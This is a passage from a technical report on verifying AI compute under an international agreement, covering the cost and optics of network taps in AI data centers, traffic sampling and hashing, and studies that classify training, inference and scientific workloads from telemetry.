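Cankaya bases the cost of external taps on a site with 200,000 chips, the size of xAI's Colossus 1, which the research group Epoch AI estimates cost $9.3 billion. Answers to users would produce about 600 gigabits per second (Gb/s) there. To allow for other traffic, the estimate multiplies this by 100. The taps would need about 300 transceivers, the modules that convert between light and electrical signals, and about 150 FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits:

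300 × $450 + 150 × $5,000 = $885,000

This is just under 0.01 percent of the site's cost. Even if traffic were another ten times higher, the share would be about 0.1 percent.

The research note gives two cost ranges for tapping the storage network, 0.3 to 0.5 percent in the main text and 0.6 to 0.75 percent in an appendix. The listed prices support the lower range. For each unit of 256 chips, worth about $12 million, FPGAs cost $15,000 to $30,000 and optical receivers $20,000 to $30,000, which comes to 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the unit's value. Some sites would also need about $40,000 of new transceivers before anyone could split the light. Adding the transceivers gives roughly the higher range, although the appendix gives that range as the cost without them.

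The storage estimate also assumes that the network is mostly idle. Cankaya puts average use at 6 percent of capacity, based on DeepSeek's file system, and provides enough processing for 12 percent by letting several units share equipment. The operator would have to avoid loading models everywhere at once, and the taps could be used to check this.

Recording all the traffic between pods is impractical, because 256 links of 400 Gb/s can carry 205 terabits per second, counting both directions. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using a selector to pass the light from one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. The equipment would cost up to $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent, and would sample about 0.01 percent of the traffic. Even a sample this small would be useful, because it would contain an average of about 33 MB of gradients from every step if the 256 chips sent gradients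 at the rate of DeepSeek's run, about 1.3 GB per chip per step.

Deeper inside a pod, many data centers use a cheaper type of fiber that leaves too little spare light for a splitter. Replacing the transceivers there would add about 1 percent to the cost of an existing site, while ordering suitable ones from the start would add only 0.1 percent. An agreement that specified the optics of future data centers early would therefore avoid most of this expense.

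All of these estimates meet Cankaya's target of less than 5 percent of the cost of the monitored computing, and most meet the stricter target of 1 percent. But they cover only materials, not the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the taps. That security could well cost more than the taps. The estimates also assume hardware that is becoming dated. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives a scale-out rate of 1.6 terabits per second for each Rubin chip, four times the rate in the example, and AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* describes network bandwidth as doubling about every two years.

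### Making sure no link bypasses the taps

Even a perfect tap is useless if the operator can send gradients over another network, and the storage network is an obvious alternative. In Cankaya's unit, the storage network's capacity is 12.5 GB/s per chip. The gradient exchange in DeepSeek's real run averaged at least 66 MB/s per chip, so moving it there would use only about half a percent of that capacity. The verifier therefore has to cover every network that could carry gradients, whatever the operator says the network is for.

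Cankaya wants a splitter on every link between pods for the same reason, even though the FPGA examines only one link at a time. If the verifier tapped a random tenth of the links, the operator could learn which ones and use the others. If every link has a splitter and nobody can predict which one the selector will choose, the operator can't rely on any link going unexamined.

Confirming that no link has been missed mostly requires physical inspection. At the edge of the building, there may be only a few fibers to check. Between pods, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 200,000 links, and inspectors would have to compare the cables and switch ports with the operator's wiring plan. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also require the operator to attest that monitoring covers every link between nodes. Their prototype monitored only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server, and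 they note that a full version would have to include every network card and the management networks.

Taps are easier to place when a data center's networks are physically separate. If one set of switches carries only storage traffic and another only traffic between chips, there are fewer paths to trace, and an inspector can tell what a cable is for by where it runs. On shared switches, the verifier has to rely more on the labels in packet headers, which the operator's equipment writes. Separation also lets the verifier match each tap to its network's traffic rate, since these rates differ by several orders of magnitude. Where networks share switches, Cankaya suggests placing several taps along a path to reveal unexpected routing. Replacing the switches could separate the networks but would disrupt the site more than adding taps to the existing cables.

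An inspection shows only how the cables ran that day. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties jointly monitor the entrances used for equipment, and that international inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips to make sure nobody adds, removes or modifies any. They consider joint monitoring of the entrances highly feasible, since fences and cameras are already common at data centers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also includes physical monitoring, along with air-gapping, which means cutting every outside connection except approved ones.

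### Order of deployment and supply

Cankaya recommends tapping the external links first, which takes so little equipment that supply is not a concern. Storage taps would follow within about a year, or within months if the matter were urgent. Taps on the links between chips would take several years, or less in an emergency. This order also gives the verifier the cheapest coverage first, but until the links between chips are tapped, the operator could exchange gradients between pods without any tap recording them.

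The main shortages would be of transceivers and of optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another and would serve as the random selectors. The research note bases its global estimate on a stock of chips equivalent to 15 million H100s, or about 58,600 units of 256. Its totals are nearly seven times too high for that stock. They match 390,600 units, or the 100 million H100 equivalents that the note expects by 2027.

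| Component | Needed for 58,600 units | Needed for 390,600 units | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical circuit switches | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 in 2023; forecast of over 50,000 in 2029 |
| Transceivers, if all storage and chip-to-chip links need new ones | 37.5 million | 250 million | Forecast of 71 million fast ones in 2026 |

With the smaller stock, the switches would take about a year of production at the 2029 rate, and the transceivers about half a year's output. With the larger stock, the switches would take nearly eight years and the transceivers three and a half, even if AI companies bought none for themselves. The larger figures are probably too pessimistic, because a newer chip counts as several H100s but does not need several times as many links. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, which would form about 79,000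 units.

Cankaya thinks that makers of optical switches could expand if there were demand, and notes that one market forecast for 2029 rose by about 40 percent within a year. Splitters are already plentiful. The operator China Mobile alone accounts for some 200 million over three years.

An inference-only rule could reduce the need for this equipment. The operator could disconnect many of the links between pods, and inspectors could check that the cables were gone. The operator would then have to keep each prefill group in the same pod as the decode group it feeds, or leave a few monitored links to carry the caches. Cankaya proposes an inference-only site for the first demonstration.

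## Copying traffic from fiber and copper links

Most taps in these plans start with a passive optical splitter. Inside it, two fibers run so close together that a small share of the light passes from one into the other and goes to the verifier's equipment, while the rest continues to its destination. The splitter has no power supply, software or network address, and adds no meaningful delay. Cankaya notes that a purely passive tap also protects the operator against sabotage, because the verifier can't use it to insert a backdoor into a training run.

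Because an active tap turns the whole signal into bits before sending it on, it can also change the timing of the traffic or clean up header fields that might hide a message. To do this, it has to recognize where each packet begins and ends, since changing the timing mid-packet would cripple the connection. The added delay would slow down every exchange between chips, but it hardly matters on the external links, where users typically wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token anyway.

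An active tap could also alter the traffic it forwards. To detect this, Cankaya proposes that the operator put passive splitters before and after the tap and compare the two copies. For a similar device that limits bandwidth, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests that each side could build its own, with the two connected in series on the same link.

Port mirroring needs no new hardware on the link, because most data-center switches can already send a copy of one port's traffic to another port. But the operator owns the switch and runs the software that decides what to copy. *PacketRaven Multimode Fiber TAPs*, a datasheet from NEOX Networks, which sells splitters, also warns that mirror ports may discard packets with errors. A mirror port can carry no more traffic than any other port, so copying all the traffic on a busy switch would take about as many spare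 ports as there are ports in use.

A programmable network card can sit behind a splitter or in the line, and its processors can sort and hash the traffic. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley compared such cards with FPGAs. The cards are easier to use in experiments, but FPGAs have better security properties.

### How much light a link can spare

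Engineers measure the loss of light in decibels (dB), which add up along a link. A loss of 3 dB leaves about half the light, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth. A splitter that passes on 95 percent and diverts 5 percent costs the live link

−10 × log₁₀(0.95) = 0.22 dB

By Cankaya's figures, imperfections in the splitter add up to 0.2 dB of loss, and the two splices that join it to the fiber add 0.1 dB, bringing the total to 0.52 dB.

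A common link of 400 Gb/s, called 400G-DR4, can serve as an example. It runs over single-mode fiber, whose core is so narrow that light can take only one path, and it reaches up to 500 meters. The fiber loses 0.4 dB per kilometer and each connector about 0.35 dB. Nvidia's reference design has four connectors on a link, because the cable passes through two patch panels. At full length, the losses are

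0.20 (fiber) + 1.40 (connectors) + 0.52 (splitter) = 2.12 dB

The link may lose at most 2.7 dB if its connectors reflect more light than the standard assumes, and slightly more if they do not. The 2.7 dB limit leaves 0.58 dB to spare. Cankaya calls a link feasible to tap if at least 1.5 dB remains, marginal between 0.5 and 1.5 dB, and infeasible below 0.5 dB, so this link is marginal and close to infeasible. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

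| Splitter | Loss on the live link | Left over with four connectors | Left over with two connectors | Light reaching the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.10 dB | 1.80 dB | None |
| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 0.58 dB | 1.28 dB | −13 to −10 dBm |
| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 0.34 dB | 1.04 dB | −10 to −7 dBm |

Under the 2.7 dB limit, no tapped link in the table reaches the comfortable range, and the 90/10 splitter with four connectors fails. Cankaya's own summary is more optimistic and rates both splitters as feasible on single-mode links with either kind of cabling. A link much shorter than 500 meters would gain up to 0.2 dB. Running cables directly between devices, without patch panels, would help more, gaining 0.7 dB.

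The verifier may also receive too little light. The last column gives the power it would get, in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), from a splitter close to a transmitter that sends 0 to 3 dBm per lane (one of the parallel streams that make up a link). A 5 percent share is 13 dB weaker than the original. The most sensitive simple receiver that Cankaya cites for this speed needs −9.7 dBm, so it could read the output of a 90/10 splitter from all but the weakest transmitters, but it could not read that of a 95/5 splitter. Avalanche photodiodes, which multiply the current that the light produces, work down to about −12.1 dBm. With a 95/5 splitter, the signal from the weakest transmitters would still be nearly 1 dB too weak for them.

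A verifier therefore has to choose between a splitter that takes enough light to strain the live link and one that leaves the verifier too little light to read reliably. An optical amplifier on the verifier's side would help, but Cankaya lists the quality of the amplified signal as an open question. Sampling links at random would also require a switch between the splitter and the receiver, and the estimates leave out the light lost in that switch.

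The 400G-DR4 format is harder to tap because it spreads its signal over four fibers in each direction. A tap has to split all four and bring the pieces to the same processor. Cankaya prefers to tap links that use one fiber in each direction.

### Fibers that are harder to split

Multimode fiber, the cheaper type common inside pods, has a core about five times as wide as that of single-mode fiber. This lets light take many paths, which blurs the signal over distance. The fiber also loses 3 dB per kilometer. Cankaya calculates that the live link keeps working only with direct cabling and a 95/5 splitter, which sends 5 percent of the light to the copy. That light is too weak to read, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength these links use.

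NEOX Networks nevertheless sells multimode splitters for links of up to 400 Gb/s, in ratios from 50/50 to 90/10. The two positions are compatible if a customer's links are short and have few connectors. An inspectorate cannot choose which links it must tap, so the product's existence is weak evidence that it would work throughout a data center.

Cankaya discusses replacing the transceivers and fiber at one level of the network with single-mode ones. Cankaya also raises the more speculative idea of putting a small electronic device between each transceiver and its socket to copy the signal before it becomes light. This might avoid the need to replace about a third of a cluster's multimode transceivers.

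In Google's TPU pods, the circulators that separate the two directions of traffic on two-way fibers lose a good deal of light, and the optical switches that connect the pod lose much of the rest. Replacing the transceivers with ordinary ones would double the number of fibers, canceling the design's main advantage of needing only half as many optical switches. Cankaya suggests that future transceivers might carry enough data per fiber to make up for this.

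Faster links make the verifier's work harder. When each lane carries twice as many symbols per second, the best simple receiver Cankaya found needs −4.8 dBm of optical power. With the same transmitters, the output of a 90/10 splitter would be 2 to 5 dB too weak, so links of 1.6 terabits per second would almost certainly need amplifiers. These cost hundreds to thousands of dollars for each link the verifier reads at one time.

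### Taps and link failures

A calculation with typical values doesn't account for the weakest links. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers showing that the amount of light reaching the receivers varies widely, with a long tail of weak links. Lasers also dim over the years. Any splitter pushes the weakest links closer to failure, and Cankaya expects even half a decibel of extra loss to measurably raise the failure rate across a large site.

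Brief link failures matter more in an AI cluster than in an ordinary data center. Cisco (2026) rates packet loss as critically important in networks between AI chips but of low importance in traditional data-center networks. In ordinary training, all copies of the model wait for one another at every step, so one faulty link can hold up thousands of chips. Meta's engineers therefore propose counting interruptions per year as well as links that fail completely.

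No one has published a measurement of how many interruptions taps would add, but with so many links, even a small increase per link would be noticeable. At a site with 200,000 links between pods, one extra interruption a year for every hundred links would add five or six a day. Interruptions would disrupt an inference-only site less, since each would affect only the requests on one unit.

If an active tap on an external link breaks, the unit behind it loses its connection to users. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day, but the output and price in the same research note, 385,000 tokens a second at $2 per million tokens, work out to about $67,000. Either way, an hour's outage costs a few thousand dollars, about as much as the FPGA in the tap, so a spare device on each link would soon pay for itself.

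### Tapping copper

The electrical signals on the newest copper links run at 224 Gb/s per lane and use four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits. The wire can weaken the signals by up to 45 dB, to about 1/30,000 of their original power, so only a chip with elaborate signal processing can recover the bits.

Some copper links already contain a retimer, a chip that cleans up the signal halfway and sends it on. It could also send a copy of the recovered bits to the verifier, but standard models have no output for this, so the manufacturer would have to add one. Current retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and Cankaya expects more at 224 Gb/s.

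IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom's Open Ethernet Fabric* gives a delay of about 250 nanoseconds for a switch chip that Broadcom designed for fast links inside a rack. Data going from one AI chip to another through such a switch would pass two retimers, which together add about half that delay. If a model has 61 layers and needs two exchanges per layer, the retimers add about 15 microseconds per token. That is about 0.1% of the 15 milliseconds per token that DeepSeek-V3 needs at best on its existing network. The added delay would matter more for faster systems and for exchanges that make many trips between chips.

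The other option is to modify the switch chip. Inside a switch such as Nvidia's NVSwitch, the data already exists as plain bits, and a small extra circuit could copy samples of it to a monitoring port. Cankaya compares the size of this circuit to that of the testing circuits chips already contain, and expects it to add no delay. But only the switch's manufacturer can make the change, so for NVLink a Chinese verifier would have to rely on a chip from an American company or find an independent way to check its output. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

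| Tap | Speed | Delay on the live link | Who must cooperate | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive splitter | 400 Gb/s products on sale | Practically none | The operator | A simple part that both sides can inspect |
| Active tap | About 400 Gb/s per mid-range FPGA, by Cankaya's estimate | Small, and partly deliberate | The operator | A device that could alter traffic, unless each side checks it |
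| Port mirroring | Up to the speed of the spare port | Practically none | The operator | The operator's switch and its software |
| Programmable network card | 162 Gb/s in Amodo's hardware hashing test | None behind a splitter | The card's maker, for software tools | The maker's chip and a large amount of software |
| Retimer on copper | 224 Gb/s per lane | About 60 nanoseconds or more | The retimer's maker | The maker's chip |
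| Modified switch chip | Samples of the switch's traffic | None expected | The switch's maker | The maker's chip |

Even with a splitter, the parties still need a way to trust the processor behind it. Cankaya thinks that building a supply chain for chips that rival states would both trust is a monumental task, and therefore has the verifier supply the processor while the operator watches its output. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* follows the same principle by keeping the security-critical parts, such as the one that computes hashes, as small as possible and separate from the powerful machines that re-run workloads.

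### Random samples from every link

The links around one 256-chip unit can carry 205 terabits per second, and recording them at full capacity would fill 2.2 million TB of storage a day. Cankaya's random sampling through an optical switch would record about 0.01 percent of this, equivalent to recording one of the 256 links at full speed, in both directions, for about 26 milliseconds of every second.

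The chance of missing a continuous training run falls quickly as samples accumulate. If each sample has a chance p of containing gradients, and the samples are independent, the chance that n samples all miss them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At the rate of DeepSeek's real training run, each chip exchanges 1.3 GB of gradients every 19.9 seconds, which takes 26 milliseconds at the link's full speed of 50 GB/s. A 26-millisecond recording made at a random moment would overlap with an exchange about 0.26 percent of the time. This is a cautious estimate, since a slower transfer would last longer and be easier to catch. The table shows the chance of missing the run if the verifier takes one sample per second.

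| Links carrying gradients | Chance per sample | Missed after 1,000 samples (17 minutes) | Missed after 10,000 samples (2.8 hours) | Missed after 86,400 samples (one day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0.26% | 7% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 26 | 0.026% | 77% | 7% | Practically zero |
| 1 | 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 42% |

Even a training run that used only one of 256 links would almost certainly appear in the samples within a month. But an operator who could see the optical switch move might pause the gradient exchange until the switch moved to another link.

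The verifier must also recognize a fragment of gradients once it has captured one, which is difficult because the numbers could belong to any layer of any model. Cankaya proposes that the operator label each transfer with the job, the type of data, the layer and the training step, so that the verifier knows which part of the declared work to compare it with. If the comparison exposed only one in ten undeclared fragments, the verifier would need ten times as many samples. Training that exchanged gradients only once every few hundred steps would also take far longer to catch.

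On the external links, the taps need to store only a hash of each sample. A hash isn't enough for the traffic between chips, because nobody normally stores that traffic and a later re-run may differ from the original in a few bits, which would change the hash completely. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps keep the sampled data itself, which at a sampling rate of 0.01 percent would be up to 221 TB a day for each unit of 256 chips. But the verifier needs only about 1,800 samples to reduce the chance of missing a run on all 256 links to 1 percent. Collecting them at one a minute would take 30 hours and produce less than 4 TB a day.

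### Keeping up with the link

Stock exchanges already capture traffic on a large scale. Automated traders compete over nanoseconds, and regulators in the United States and Europe require accurate records of what each trader did. Cankaya cites the German exchange Deutsche Börse, which has disclosed that it uses dozens of FPGA-based devices from Metamako, now part of Arista, to record all the traffic of traders whose computers are in its data center. Another product, the LDA NeoTap X, captures 100 Gb/s, timestamps each packet to within 100 picoseconds and stores 60 TB, enough for 80 minutes of traffic at full speed.

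Cankaya concludes from these examples that capture among parties who distrust each other already works in practice. The examples show that FPGAs can record traffic at high speed without losing packets, and that the records can meet legal requirements. But an exchange installs the taps in its own building, on its own network, and can exclude a trader who interferes with them. Under a treaty, the taps would be in the monitored party's building, and that party could be a state. A closer precedent for hardware security is the SDoT network card from the German company Infodas, which handles classified data up to NATO SECRET. A secure facility configures the card's FPGA after manufacture to defend against hidden circuits added at the factory.

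Exchange taps mostly store what they capture, whereas a verification tap has to hash it. Engineers at the company Amodo Design tested how fast ordinary hardware can do this on a link of 400 Gb/s. As Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* explains, such a link can carry 595 million packets a second if they all have the minimum size of 64 bytes. At that rate, a short hash soon repeats by chance. For a hash with N possible values, the first repetition comes on average after

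√(πN/2) packets

This takes about nine seconds with 64-bit hashes and more than a thousand years with 128-bit hashes, so Amodo considered only hashes of 128 bits or longer.

The engineers first hashed data that was already in the memory of a server with 32 processor cores. The fastest method, SipHash, exceeded 400 Gb/s at every packet size. Then they sent artificial traffic to the server from a second machine, and the work of receiving each packet became the bottleneck. With packets of 512 bytes or less, none of the methods kept up with the traffic. At 1,500 bytes, all except BLAKE3 kept up. BLAKE3 kept up only at 9,000 bytes, a size AI data centers often use for bulk transfers.

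These results suggest that an operator could cheat by sending gradients in small packets to overwhelm the tap. SipHash and its closest competitor, AES-GMAC, depend on a secret key, and neither is designed to withstand someone who knows it. The operator needs the key to recompute the hashes and check that the tap is not leaking secrets, but once the operator has it, the hashes no longer reliably prevent forgery. BLAKE3 avoids this problem but was the slowest method in the tests.

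Amodo had hoped a programmable network card would be a cheaper solution. Nvidia's BlueField-3 card is rated for 400 Gb/s links, but its encryption hardware hashed only 162 Gb/s, regardless of packet size. Each packet had to travel from the card's memory to the hashing circuit and back, which used up the memory's capacity. The card's 16 general-purpose cores also could not reach 400 Gb/s with any method.

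Amodo concludes that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips, because a large server for every link would be hard to accept in a data center with tens of thousands of links. Cankaya calculates that hashing 400 Gb/s with SHA-3, a standard method that needs no secret key, would take up about 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA, and sorting the packets would take up another 5 to 10 percent. Amodo plans to build an FPGA version but has not yet done so.

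The tests also left out much of what a tap would face in a data center, since they used artificial traffic and no optical splitter. Amodo has not yet examined links of 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s, and it regards exactly what to hash as the most important open question. Nobody normally keeps the headers that network equipment adds to each packet, so the operator cannot later reproduce a hash that includes them. Cankaya estimates that storing the headers as well would roughly triple the verifier's storage needs.

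Less is public about Ulyssean's 2025 prototype. Entrepreneurs First says the company was founded that year and builds hardware and software for AI data centers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical taps from both companies but give no speed, test results or details of the links, so the Ulyssean prototype is not yet evidence that taps work at the speeds of an AI cluster.

Neither company has reported a test in which an opponent tried to bypass or tamper with an installed tap. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's progress report on the building blocks of AI verification notes significant progress on algorithms but grades both physical security and the assurance that taps are correctly installed as "not on track".

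## Telling training, inference and scientific computing apart from telemetry

After collecting measurements from a tap or a switch, the verifier still has to work out what kind of computing produced them. Researchers usually use a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples which measurements go with which kind of computing. Most tests so far have used telemetry, the measurements that chips, switches and software report about themselves, because it needs no new hardware.

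### From byte counts to a classification

Byte counters provide the simplest network data, the total number of bytes that crossed a link in each interval. Flow records add the sender, recipient, time and size of each transfer. The verifier can use flow records to build a communication matrix, a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the number of bytes that chip i sent to chip j.

The next step is to reduce each stretch of data, called a window, to features: numbers that summarize it. Average and peak rates describe volume. For periodicity, a common feature is the autocorrelation, which compares a series of readings x with the same series shifted by k places:

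r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ (xₜ − m)²

where m is the average reading. If bursts return every 20 seconds, r is high for a shift of 20 seconds and low for a shift of 10. Symmetry features compare what each chip sends with what it receives, which helps to separate gradient exchange from one-way transfers such as model loading. Graph features describe the matrix: how many partners each chip has, and whether they form rings, trees or groups in which everyone talks to everyone.

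Infrequent readings can erase the periodic features. Detecting a cycle takes at least two readings per cycle, so a 19.9-second training step, like DeepSeek's, needs a reading about every 10 seconds. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 chips whose operators read the switch counters every 60 seconds. That smoothed out the bursts, and nobody could attribute the counts to single jobs. Shared clusters make attribution harder still. According to *MonkeyTree*, almost half of the jobs in a report from Alibaba were fragmented, and when many such jobs share a rack, their traffic mixes on the same uplinks.

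Finally, the researchers train the classifier on some of the data and test it on the rest. If pieces of one run appear in both sets, the classifier may simply recognize the run. A stricter test holds out whole programs or whole chip models. This is closer to a verifier's situation, because an operator will eventually run software that nobody has labeled.

### Twenty-nine scientific programs

The method was first used in scientific computing, where laboratories wanted to know whether someone was misusing their supercomputers, for example to crack passwords. *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) used 1,681 logs from 29 programs, collected for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The programs simulated systems such as the atmosphere, plasmas and molecules, and ran with between 1 and 16,384 processes.

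These programs exchange data through MPI, a standard set of commands for passing messages. A logging library recorded each type of call, its sender and recipient, the number of bytes and how often it recurred. One entry, for instance, was a send of 599,136 bytes to process 1, repeated 26 times. The researchers took a balanced sample equal to 5 percent of the data and trained three classifiers to name the program behind each entry. They scored them by

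F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of a program's calls that the classifier recognized, and precision is the share of calls assigned to a program that came from it. A simple classifier that treated the features as independent scored 80.7 percent. The two that considered combinations of features scored 88.1 and 88.3 percent.

Most of the classifier's mistakes were between programs that use the same kind of algorithm or the same mathematical library. The hardest program to recognize, a materials-science code called PARATEC, had a recall of 63.1 percent, and the classifier often labeled it as VASP, another materials-science code. Such mistakes matter little to a verifier, who only needs to know that the program is a simulation. Less helpfully, one program can produce several patterns. NAMD, a molecular simulator, produced a visibly different communication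 matrix when the researchers gave it a different arrangement of molecules.

The scores are probably too high in one respect, because the test split the data by call rather than by run, so the classifier had most likely seen other calls from the same run. But they also understate what the method could do, since a verifier could judge a run by thousands of calls together. Every program in the test was one of the 29 in the training data, so the scores don't measure how well the classifier handles unfamiliar programs. The logs came from a library inside the programs, which an operator could leave out to hide its activity. A tap would record sizes, times and addresses, but the verifier would have to infer the type of call.

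### Simulations that look like training

None of the 29 programs trained a neural network, so the study does not show how easily a classifier could confuse simulations with training. *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026) calls the communication patterns of scientific and AI workloads markedly different, but lists the all-reduce among the standard operations of both. It also notes that scientific programs increasingly run on GPUs, so an AI data center could have legitimate simulations to declare.

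Many simulations divide space into a grid and give each processor one block. After every time step, the processors exchange the values at the edges of their blocks. *GPU-centric Communication Schemes for HPC and ML Applications* (2025) describes this neighbor exchange as regular, usually with no more than one message per pair of processors in each phase. The exchange forms lines near the diagonal of the communication matrix, as does the simplest kind of training. Li and colleagues note that with data parallelism alone the matrix shows a diagonal line whatever the model, and that pipeline parallelism adds two more lines.

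Average traffic volume doesn't always distinguish training from scientific computing either. Konishi and colleagues ran a standard solver benchmark on a grid of 55.9 billion points, divided among 784 processes. If each process had a roughly cubic block of 71 million points, its surface held about a million values, or 8 MB at eight bytes each. Exchanging all the surface values eight times a second would match the 66 MB/s of average gradient traffic per chip in DeepSeek's training run. The size and timing of the bursts would still differ, because DeepSeek's chips each had 1.3 GB to send once every 20 seconds.

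The second shared pattern is the all-to-all exchange, in which every processor sends data to every other. *Resource Allocation in HyperX Networks* (2026) lists its typical uses as AI model parallelism and the Fourier transform, which is common in physics codes. A Fourier transform usually sends equal pieces in a fixed order, whereas expert traffic in a mixture-of-experts model depends on the tokens. But Li and colleagues found that expert traffic becomes more uniform as training progresses, because the model learns to spread tokens evenly over its experts. Expert traffic should therefore look more like a Fourier transform's late in a run than at the start.

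| Pattern | In simulations | In AI work | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor exchange | Fluids, fusion and other problems on a grid | Gradients sent around a ring; pipeline stages | Small, frequent messages, against large bursts at the end of each step |
| All-to-all | Fourier transforms | Expert traffic, in training and inference | Equal pieces, against pieces that vary with the tokens |
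| All-reduce | Totals computed by iterative solvers | Gradients; tensor parallelism | Often a few numbers, against gradients as large as the model |
| Irregular pairs | Sorting and other data analysis | Requests and KV caches | Direction, and timing that follows users |

Scientific codes that use Fourier transforms and mixture-of-experts training are probably the hardest pair to tell apart, since both can fill the scale-out network with all-to-all traffic at regular intervals. Fewer scientific codes resemble ordinary training of a dense model, which produces a large all-reduce every few seconds.

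*NVBleed* (2025), a paper on security attacks, provides the most direct comparison. It describes a spy program that reads a counter of the bytes received over NVLink and times its own transfers to detect when the link is busy. The attack had to identify which of 18 programs was running, eight of them molecular-dynamics benchmarks and ten of them small neural networks in training. The best F1 score was 97.8 percent with two chips on a cloud machine and 85.4 percent with eight, still far better than guessing. The chips were several generations old, the tests included no language models or inference, and the classifier was trained on earlier recordings of every program.

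### Nine counters on single servers

The most thorough test that includes inference uses counters built into the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They read nine counters once a second: chip utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between a chip and the rest of its server.

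The classifier was a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on the answer. Its inputs were 166 features computed from each window of up to a minute, mostly averages, spreads and other statistics of each counter, along with autocorrelations and measures of periodicity. The version meant for use has two stages. The first decides whether the work is AI, and the second separates training from inference by how the readings change over time. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power and memory because they vary with the chip and are easy to imitate.

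Of 286 measured configurations of non-training work, 101 fell within the range typical of training for the amount of arithmetic performed per byte fetched from memory. Using this ratio alone would have misclassified about a third of the configurations, which was a good reason to rely on changes over time.

With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. It correctly classified 98.9 percent of training and misclassified 3.06 percent of other work as training. No run appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers then held out more data. They also tried to disguise training from the classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise in all.

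| What the classifier had not seen | Result |
|---|---|
| The run | 98.2% accuracy |
| The chip model | Above 99% accuracy on all nine |
| The workload, without disguise | 97.6% average accuracy |
| The family of disguise | 92.2% average accuracy |
| Disguises of training spread over several chips | 99.6–100% detection |
| The two families designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% and 87% detection |

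New chips were an easier test than the table suggests, because the classifier had already been trained on the same workloads on other chips. It did worse on unfamiliar disguises, detecting only 59 percent of cases in one of the earlier families, which was designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. Once the training data included examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time, so the advantage goes to whichever side adapted most recently.

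The study is indirect evidence about network taps. It shows that slow measurements without any content can separate training from inference under laboratory conditions, and that many attempts to prevent this fail. It does not show what a classifier could do with network traffic alone, because seven of the nine counters do not measure communication and none measures NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier learned to recognize NVLink traffic during training, but it could have done so only indirectly, for example through dips in power while the chips waited for one another.

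Each experiment also ran on a single server with at most eight chips, so none of the traffic crossed the scale-out network. In a larger cluster, data bound for the network card would normally cross PCIe and appear in two of the counters. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many nodes to be just as distinctive. They say they did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, which is what most compliant data centers would be running.

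### Results from switches

LLMPrism, which finds training jobs in switch records, uses data closer to what a tap would capture. It groups chips by graph shape and, because its records don't include traffic inside a server, merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. Using one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 chips, Jiang and colleagues found 19 separate training jobs, which the jobs' owners helped to confirm.

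The tool also used the graph to correct its mistakes about which pairs of chips were exchanging gradients. Using flow sizes alone, it was 96 percent accurate with one minute of data from jobs on 1,024 chips. If chip A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same group. Applying this rule raised accuracy to 100 percent. A verifier could use similar consistency rules, because training creates a traffic pattern across many chips that is harder to fake than the traffic of one chip.

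| Study | Data | Largest system | What it told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whalen and colleagues | Log of MPI calls | 16,384 processes | 29 scientific programs |
| *NVBleed* | NVLink counter and delays | 8 chips | Molecular simulations and small training jobs |
| Jiang and colleagues | Flow records from switches | 2,880 chips | Training jobs, and their division of work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on each chip | 8 chips | Training, inference and other work |
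| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Traffic between two nodes | 4 chips | Training and inference, by volume, without a trained classifier |

None of these studies tests whether network traffic can be used to distinguish training, inference and scientific computing on a production-scale cluster, as a treaty would require. The two large systems in the table ran no inference, and the studies that included inference used eight chips or fewer. In their survey of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart described the differences between training and inference in such high-level measurements as speculative. Later work by Rahman and Tajdari makes that description too cautious for single servers, but it still applies to whole clusters. Reinforcement learning makes the categories harder to separate because it mixes training with inference.

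### Counters the operator controls

All the telemetry in these studies passes through the machine operator's own software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that an operator could report made-up numbers, or replay a recording of permitted work while running something else. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the data it receives would look like inference. The operator could also fake the byte counters and flow records from its own switches.

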